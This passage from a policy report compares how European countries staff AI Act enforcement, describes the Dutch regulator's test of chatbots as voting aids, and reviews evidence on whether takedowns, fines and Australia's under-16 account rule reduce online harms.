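Ireland tried to avoid the delay by relying on existing regulators. In 2025 it designated 15 existing bodies as market surveillance authorities, each for its own sector. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI Office will be statutory independent body* (2026) describes the plan for a central authority to coordinate them and perform some functions for all of them. The government published the outline of the law in February 2026. Parliament passed the law without amendment, and the president signed it on 21 July. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *AI Office of Ireland established under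 the AI Regulation Bill 2026* (2026) announced Paul Byrne as the office's first chief executive.

Ireland's approach was quick, at least formally. The 15 regulators had inspectors and legal departments from the first day, but it is unknown how many of them can examine an AI system. The coordinating office came about a year later, and a minister served as the contact point until then. According to Matheson's *Irish Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 signed into law* (2026), the Act takes effect only on dates the minister sets by order. Ireland still needed a new body, but its task is smaller than AESIA's.

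The Dutch government started with coordination. In a letter to parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2023), it reasoned that algorithms often cross the boundaries between sectors and laws, so regulators should share information about risks and incidents. The algorithm unit was responsible for coordinating this. When the government consulted experts about enlarging the unit, they advised against adding goals that would distract it (Officiële Bekendmakingen, *Belangrijkste rode draden uit expertsessies opschaling DCA*).

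The unit still has no clear mandate under the AI Act. Under the Dutch draft law, the AP and the inspectorate for digital infrastructure would share the coordinating role, with the inspectorate as contact point. In March 2026 the AP complained about the lack of progress in designing supervision and urged the new government to hurry, according to MLex's *Speed up AI Act implementation, Dutch data watchdog urges government* (2026). By using an existing regulator, the Netherlands avoided the years Spain spent on recruitment, but the government has since spent as long deciding what the regulator may do.

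No country has yet had a publicly reported dispute between its AI Act authorities, and few are likely before the high-risk rules apply. On present evidence, a small country would probably do best with a shared technical unit inside an established regulator, with its own protected budget. A large country that would employ several hundred people has less to lose from building a separate agency, but both arrangements require finding experts.

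### Hiring

AESIA's recruitment shows how slow public hiring can be. It advertised 19 permanent posts in March 2025, and its list of successful candidates, the *Resolución de la Dirección* (2026), is dated 1 July 2026, more than 15 months later. The list has 15 names, leaving four posts unfilled. Only four of the 15 took posts as specialists in computing or mathematics. Most of the others will be general graduate staff, with one each in communications, institutional relations and AI innovation.

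If all 15 took up their posts and nobody left, the agency would have 50 people. Some of the 15 may replace the nine temporary staff, which would put the total between 41 and 50.

Established bodies have the same difficulty, as the vacancies in Britain's National Cyber Crime Unit and the departures from Portugal's data protection authority show.

Pay is the usual explanation for slow hiring. In AESIA's plan, a specialist on a contract costs the agency about €75,300 a year and the director about €118,000, and employees receive less than these gross amounts. Leading AI companies offer experienced engineers several times as much. The size of the gap is uncertain because no enforcer has published a comparison for equivalent jobs, but it is smaller for lawyers and auditors than for people who can evaluate a frontier model. Pay doesn't explain the whole delay. A candidate who applied to AESIA in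 spring 2025 had to wait until summer 2026 for an offer, and the best applicants are the most likely to have found other work by then.

Public bodies can compete for staff on terms other than pay. The AI Office, whose safety unit consists mostly of technical staff, can offer work on the most capable models in the world, which few employers outside the AI laboratories can match. A national authority that checks recruitment software cannot offer this, but it may not need the same people, since much of its work is statistics and auditing.

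### Pooling, borrowing and contracting

Regulators that cannot hire enough specialists can share them. The European Data Protection Board runs a Support Pool of Experts, which pays outside specialists to help national authorities with particular tasks, such as developing a method for auditing AI systems. This suits small authorities, which may need a machine-learning specialist for only a few weeks a year. It works less well for long cases, because the authority has to defend the technical findings in court, perhaps years after the expert has left. Authorities can also share what they have learned, as AESIA has done with Poland and Lithuania. AESIA had only about 35 people when it did this, which suggests that the other authorities had little capacity.

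A regulator could also borrow expertise from an AI security institute. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, is a government research body that tests advanced models but cannot fine anyone. Its staff have experience that hardly any regulator can match, but much of their access depends on agreements with developers. If a regulator used the results of a voluntary test to punish a company, other companies might stop agreeing to tests. It is safer for the institute to lend staff or teach methods, and for the regulator to gather evidence using its own powers.

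Contracting is the quickest way to add capacity, and AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, is relying on it heavily. In August 2026 the cabinet authorised the agency to commit €6.7 million to agreements and services from 2026 to 2028 (Ministerio de Hacienda, *Autorizada la modificación de los límites de gasto*, 2026).

| AESIA's planned agreements and contracts, 2026–2028 | Total |
|---|---|
| Management support | €2.25 million |
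| University chairs in AI | €2.0 million |
| Regulatory sandbox, where companies test systems under supervision | €1.53 million |
| Agreement with CiTIUS, a research centre at the University of Santiago de Compostela | €0.3 million |
| Agreement on tests in real conditions | €0.3 million |
| Agreement on AI safety or security (the Spanish word covers both) | €0.2 million |
| Case-management software and auxiliary services | €0.16 million |

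The largest item, a third of the total, pays for administrative help. The agreements on testing and on safety or security, which come closest to examining AI systems, are worth €0.5 million over three years. The chairs may train people the agency can hire later, but they will not help it with a case next year.

Contractors also bring conflicts of interest, because the firms that can test AI systems often work for the companies that make them. The Commission has to consider these ties when it appoints outside evaluators, and a national authority in a small market may find that every qualified firm has them.

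### The Dutch test of chatbots

A regulator can avoid most of these problems on some questions because it can answer them without seeing inside the system. For example, before the Dutch parliamentary election of 29 October 2025, the AP compared four well-known chatbots with two online voting aids, Kieskompas and StemWijzer (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025)). The chatbots included ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, according to DutchNews' *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025).

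A voting aid asks people whether they agree with a series of political statements and shows which parties' positions are closest to theirs. Researchers can use one to test a chatbot by giving it a set of views that match one party and checking whether it recommends that party.

In more than 56 percent of cases, the chatbots put one of the same two parties first, whatever the user had asked. They chose the far-right PVV about 30 percent of the time and the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA about 25 percent. For one chatbot, the two parties' combined share was above 80 percent. D66, the VVD, the SP and the PvdD rarely came up, and four others, including the Christian Democrats (CDA), almost never did, even when the voter's positions matched theirs perfectly, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025).

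The chatbots sent right-leaning voters to the PVV and left-leaning voters to GroenLinks-PvdA, so they did not lean consistently to one side. This would favour the best-known party on each side and hurt the parties in between. The Jakarta Post's *Don't ask AI how to vote, says Dutch watchdog* (2025) reports that the AP attributed the faults to the way the chatbots work and did not think they were deliberately biased.

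The test measured the chatbots' answers, not how many voters asked for advice or followed it. D66, which the chatbots rarely recommended, later won the most votes. The result applies only to the versions available that autumn, and companies update their chatbots every few months.

The test was inexpensive and well timed. The AP published it on 21 October, eight days before the vote, and needed no company documents, access to the models or court order. Anyone with accounts on the chatbots could repeat it. The main skill needed was choosing a fair comparison, which a data protection authority with a few good analysts can do as well as a new AI agency. The method would not work for the AI Office's questions about escaped models, because that evidence is inside the companies.

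After the test, the AP could only issue a warning. It advised voters not to use chatbots for voting advice, because how they work is unclear and hard to verify. Bad advice about parties does not in itself breach data protection law. The AI Act treats systems intended to influence votes as high-risk, but general chatbots are not intended for that, and the high-risk rules had not begun to apply.

The AI Office in Brussels was responsible for the models behind the chatbots, but it could not compel a company to do anything until August 2026. The Commission has not announced any measure in response to the test. As far as their content is known, the office's first requests to providers that August did not mention elections. If the AP repeated the test before the next Dutch election, it could pass its results to the AI Office, which can now demand an explanation.

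## Does enforcement reduce the harm?

Researchers could repeat the Dutch chatbot test after a regulator has acted to see whether the answers have improved. Few enforcers have such a measure. Most count notices, arrests and fines, which measure their activity rather than its effect. If a police force doubles its arrests, it may have deterred offenders, or there may be twice as many of them.

To show that enforcement reduced a harm, a researcher needs to know the level of harm before the enforcer acted and have a comparison group that enforcement did not affect, since the harm might have fallen anyway. The measure should come from outside the enforcer, because complaint numbers rise with publicity as well as with harm. The studies that come closest to this standard are about an older cybercrime.

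### Police takedowns of attack services

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites known as "booters" sell these attacks for a few dollars a month, and some buyers are teenagers who want to disconnect an opponent from an online game. Like nudify services, booters let people with no technical skill do harm cheaply. Unlike fake nudes, the attacks leave traces that outsiders can count. Researchers run "honeypots", machines that imitate the vulnerable servers attackers exploit, and record each attempt to misuse them.

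In December 2018 an international police operation seized 15 booter domains. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) examined five months of traffic at a large internet exchange and two internet providers. Attack traffic fell only temporarily, and one booter soon resumed at a new web address. A 2019 Cambridge study of the same operation found that attacks recovered within about six weeks. The largest surviving booters took over much of the seized sites' business.

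*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025), a later study led by Cambridge researchers, examined a much bigger operation. American, British and Dutch police seized sites in two waves, arrested several operators and set up fake booters that warned visitors they were breaking the law.

| Operation | Seized | Returned | Attacks afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | 15 domains | At least one booter | Fell for about six weeks |
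| December 2022 | 48 booters | 25, after a median of 19 hours | Fell by 20–40 percent for at most six weeks |
| May 2023 | 11 booters | All 11, after a median of 42 hours | No clear change |

The researchers used four records of attacks: data from two honeypot networks, alerts from a security company's customers and the totals that booters advertise on their own sites. They compared the weekly counts with those predicted from earlier trends and seasonal patterns. All four fell after the first wave, so a quirk in one dataset is unlikely to explain the result. But police tend to time these operations for Christmas, when attacks often dip anyway, so the measured fall may overstate the effect. Some of the researchers had also helped police choose the targets, but this gave them no reason to find that the effect was short, as they did.

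Booters that returned under new names attracted 80 to 90 percent fewer visits than the originals, but the number of attacks recovered. The two largest booters, which accounted for more than half of all self-reported attacks, survived both waves of takedowns, and smaller ones opened. The drop in visits to the returning sites is therefore a poor guide to the harm.

The most lasting effect came from a much cheaper measure, search advertisements that Britain's NCA bought from December 2017 to June 2018 to warn people looking for booters that the attacks were illegal. The 2019 Cambridge study found that attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months while attacks on other countries continued to rise. This comparison makes the evidence stronger than a simple before-and-after count. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds, and its effect disappeared soon after the advertisements stopped.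 When police elsewhere in Europe copied it, the short-term results were mixed.

### Data protection fines

The evidence on GDPR fines is more indirect, partly because most violations happen inside companies, where outsiders cannot count them. Regulators know how many fines they have imposed, but not how many companies were breaking the law before and after the fines.

Share prices are one indirect measure of enforcement's effect. Across 25 announcements of GDPR fines, mostly against European companies, their shares did about 1 percent worse than expected over the following days. A fall in the share price gives managers a reason to avoid the next fine, but it does not show that they changed how the company handles personal data.

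In noyb's survey of data protection professionals, most respondents thought that a fine on their own company would push its managers towards compliance, and most thought fines on other organisations would help too. Respondents see decisions that outsiders don't, but they were predicting what their managers would do. Many also work in compliance, which becomes more important when regulators impose fines, and noyb campaigns for more fines.

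Companies have responded differently to data protection fines. Privacy Laws & Business' *Are data protection fines effective?* says Vodafone cooperated with the regulator, improved its processes and paid. Clearview AI ignored its fines. Neither case shows what fines do on average, and Vodafone might have improved its processes without one.

A proper test of whether fines deter other companies would look at conduct that outsiders can observe, such as whether websites set tracking cookies before visitors consent. Researchers could scan a few thousand sites before and after a large fine, then compare companies in the fined company's industry and country with similar ones elsewhere. Scans cannot detect the breaches that matter most with AI, such as training a model on private messages. For those, a regulator would have to inspect a sample of companies, including some that nobody had complained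 about.

### Australia's under-16 account rule

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. The rule is not about AI, but eSafety enforces it, and both eSafety and outside researchers surveyed children before and after it took effect.

Platforms removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts in the first half of December, according to eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*. By the start of March they had stopped more than 310,000 others, but many children still had accounts or could open new ones (eSafety, 2026). Social Media Today quotes eSafety's caution that the 4.7 million are accounts, not children who lost access. One child may have had several accounts and kept some of them.

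eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) gives a better idea of the outcome. It surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 shortly before or around the start of the rule and again in March and April 2026.

| Children aged 10 to 15 | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Had a YouTube account | 33.2% | 23.3% |
| Had a TikTok account | 28.2% | 21.7% |
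| Had an Instagram account | 21.6% | 19.3% |
| Had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |

The share of children with an account fell by about a fifth, but the share who used the platforms fell by only about a twentieth. Children can watch videos without logging in or borrow a parent's or friend's account. The true changes may be smaller, because children may be less willing to admit to having an account once the law forbids platforms from providing one. The survey had no comparison group, and eSafety was assessing its own rule, though Stanford University researchers helped design the study and reviewed the report.

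In *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026) surveyed 436 teenagers before the rule took effect and 408 of them again three months later. Their main test compared teenagers just under 16 with those just over 16. The two groups are nearly the same age, so a sudden gap in their social media use would probably be due to the law.

The study found no detectable gap between teenagers just under and just over 16. But the estimate for daily use rested on only 87 teenagers close to the age limit, and the uncertainty range ran from a fall of 92 percentage points to a rise of 83. The study was designed to detect a fall of about 45 points, far more than a new rule was likely to achieve in three months. Some of those just over 16 at the second survey had been 15 when the rule began, which would make any difference harder to detect.

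The simpler figures weakly suggest a modest effect. Daily use fell from 78 to 69 percent among 14- and 15-year-olds, hardly changed among 12- and 13-year-olds, and rose from 80 to 89 percent among those aged 16 and over. A small early effect is possible, but a dramatic one is unlikely.

These early results date from before eSafety had taken any platform to court over the rule. *Social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the regulator announced a move towards enforcement at the end of March and was still preparing a case against Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube in October. Half of the children who still had an account told eSafety that the platform had not asked them to confirm their age. Another 18 percent said the platform had estimated their age wrongly. Court penalties might get platforms to correct these failures. Penalties would have less effect on the 37 percent who had listed their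 age as 16 or over, unless platforms also stopped relying on the age that users enter.

There were early signs of children moving to other services. The share using Pinterest rose from 16.6 to 21.8 percent, and the share using BeReal rose from 0.2 to 2.2 percent. The rule covered neither at the time. Children also used messaging services and online games more often. They do not seem to have turned to chatbots for company. In the survey by Barnes and colleagues, 23 to 40 percent of each age group reported spending less time with AI companions, and only 8 to 12 percent reported spending more. The share of parents who did not know that their child had used social media in the past month rose from 23 to 33 percent, which could make children less safe.

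### Nudify services and the end of MrDeepFakes

eSafety's published visit counts for nudify services date from before the services left Australia, so the effect of its cases on the number of fake nudes is unknown. Counts of the images themselves are rare. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, identified 24,105 sexual fakes of real people on 4chan, the image board that Ofcom has fined. People who were not celebrities made up 55.8 percent of the targets, compared with 4.7 percent in earlier studies. Those studies looked at other kinds of site, so part of the difference may come from where the researchers looked. The count could serve as a baseline if someone repeated it after Ofcom or a court had forced 4chan to change.

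The closest thing to a before-and-after study concerns MrDeepFakes, once among the largest sites for sexual deepfakes. It closed in early May 2025, a week after the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act. Its operators blamed a "critical service provider" that had permanently ended its service. Journalists suggested a link with the Act, but nobody has confirmed one. eSafety's case was against Anthony Rotondo, who had posted images on the site, not against its operators, and his penalty came four months after the site closed.

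Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, tested whether the vote and the closure reduced activity on 4chan and two unnamed sites. For each site they built a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of sections for other kinds of pornography whose activity had followed the same trend as the deepfake section's before the vote. They attributed any later difference between the deepfake section and the mix to the two events.

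| Section of the site | Extra posts per week after the vote | Clear difference from the comparison? |
|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | +737 | Yes |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | +103 | Yes |
| Website B, "Fakes" | +17 | No |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | –65 | No |
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | Largest of ten boards, too few for a firmer test |

None of the three sites in the study showed a sustained fall in deepfake activity, which is good evidence that the two events did not stop the trade. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts on 4chan's request board, 86 percent asked for a sexual fake, often of a girlfriend, classmate or coworker.

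This is weaker evidence that the two events caused the growth. AI tools improved during 2025, which would have raised the number of deepfakes but not of other pornography, and the comparison sections cannot correct for that. Activity on Website A began to pull ahead in March, before either event, around the time of a British deadline under the Online Safety Act. Users who left MrDeepFakes are also unlikely to account for the whole increase. An earlier count found 48,734 posts there, an average of roughly 130 a week over the site's seven years, while Website A alone gained 737 a week.

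The study also ended in September 2025, eight months before the Act's 48-hour removal rule took effect, so it tested only the effects of the law's announcement and the loss of one site. It could provide a baseline for measuring whether the Federal Trade Commission's enforcement reduces the number of fakes.

### Displacement and deterrence

Displacement means that users move to another service when one closes, while deterrence means that users or operators give up for fear of the consequences. According to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), MrDeepFakes itself opened a week after Reddit banned a deepfake forum, and many of the forum's members moved there. In 2018 two large American sex advertising sites closed after Congress passed laws against online trafficking. Within months the number of advertisements had risen, as had visits to sites outside American jurisdiction.

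Users sometimes move elsewhere only until the original service returns. When the harassment forum Kiwi Farms went offline after a campaign to cut off its services, its users gathered on the messaging app Telegram, but *No Easy Way Out* (2023) found that they returned soon after the forum reopened. Repeat action is therefore important, and the relaunch of the first nudify services in Australia also suggests that regulators should check blocked services months later.

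Displacement is rarely complete, though. Nearly half of the booters police seized in December 2022 never came back, and some operators put their code up for sale. On a hacking forum, people who had assumed that police lacked the skill to catch them now talked about the risk of arrest. These are signs of deterrence among sellers and casual users, but the number of attacks did not stay down, perhaps because a small group of committed customers accounted for many of them.

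Nudify services probably have more casual users than deepfake forums do. A teenager who finds an app through an advertisement may not look for another if it disappears, whereas someone who has spent years on a forum will. If so, closing nudify services would be more effective than the takedown studies suggest, provided that replacements are hard to find. They have not always been. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* cites an audit of Google, Yahoo and Bing in which every search engine led to a nudify app within the first 20 results. Action against search engines and app stores could therefore matter as much as action against the services themselves. Another cheap option, similar to the NCA's advertisements, would be to show a warning to people who search for these tools.

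eSafety is well placed to find out which effect is stronger. Several services blocked Australians while staying open elsewhere, so New Zealand could serve as a comparison group. A researcher could track visits from both countries to the blocked services and to their likely replacements for six months on either side of the block. Commercial estimates of web traffic would be good enough to start with: Vu and colleagues found that such estimates were too low but closely followed the true pattern of visits to seized booters. The main weakness would be users who disguise their location. After Britain introduced age checks, subscriptions to services that do this rose by more than 1,000 percent in some cases, so part of any fall in Australian visits could reappear as visits from other countries.
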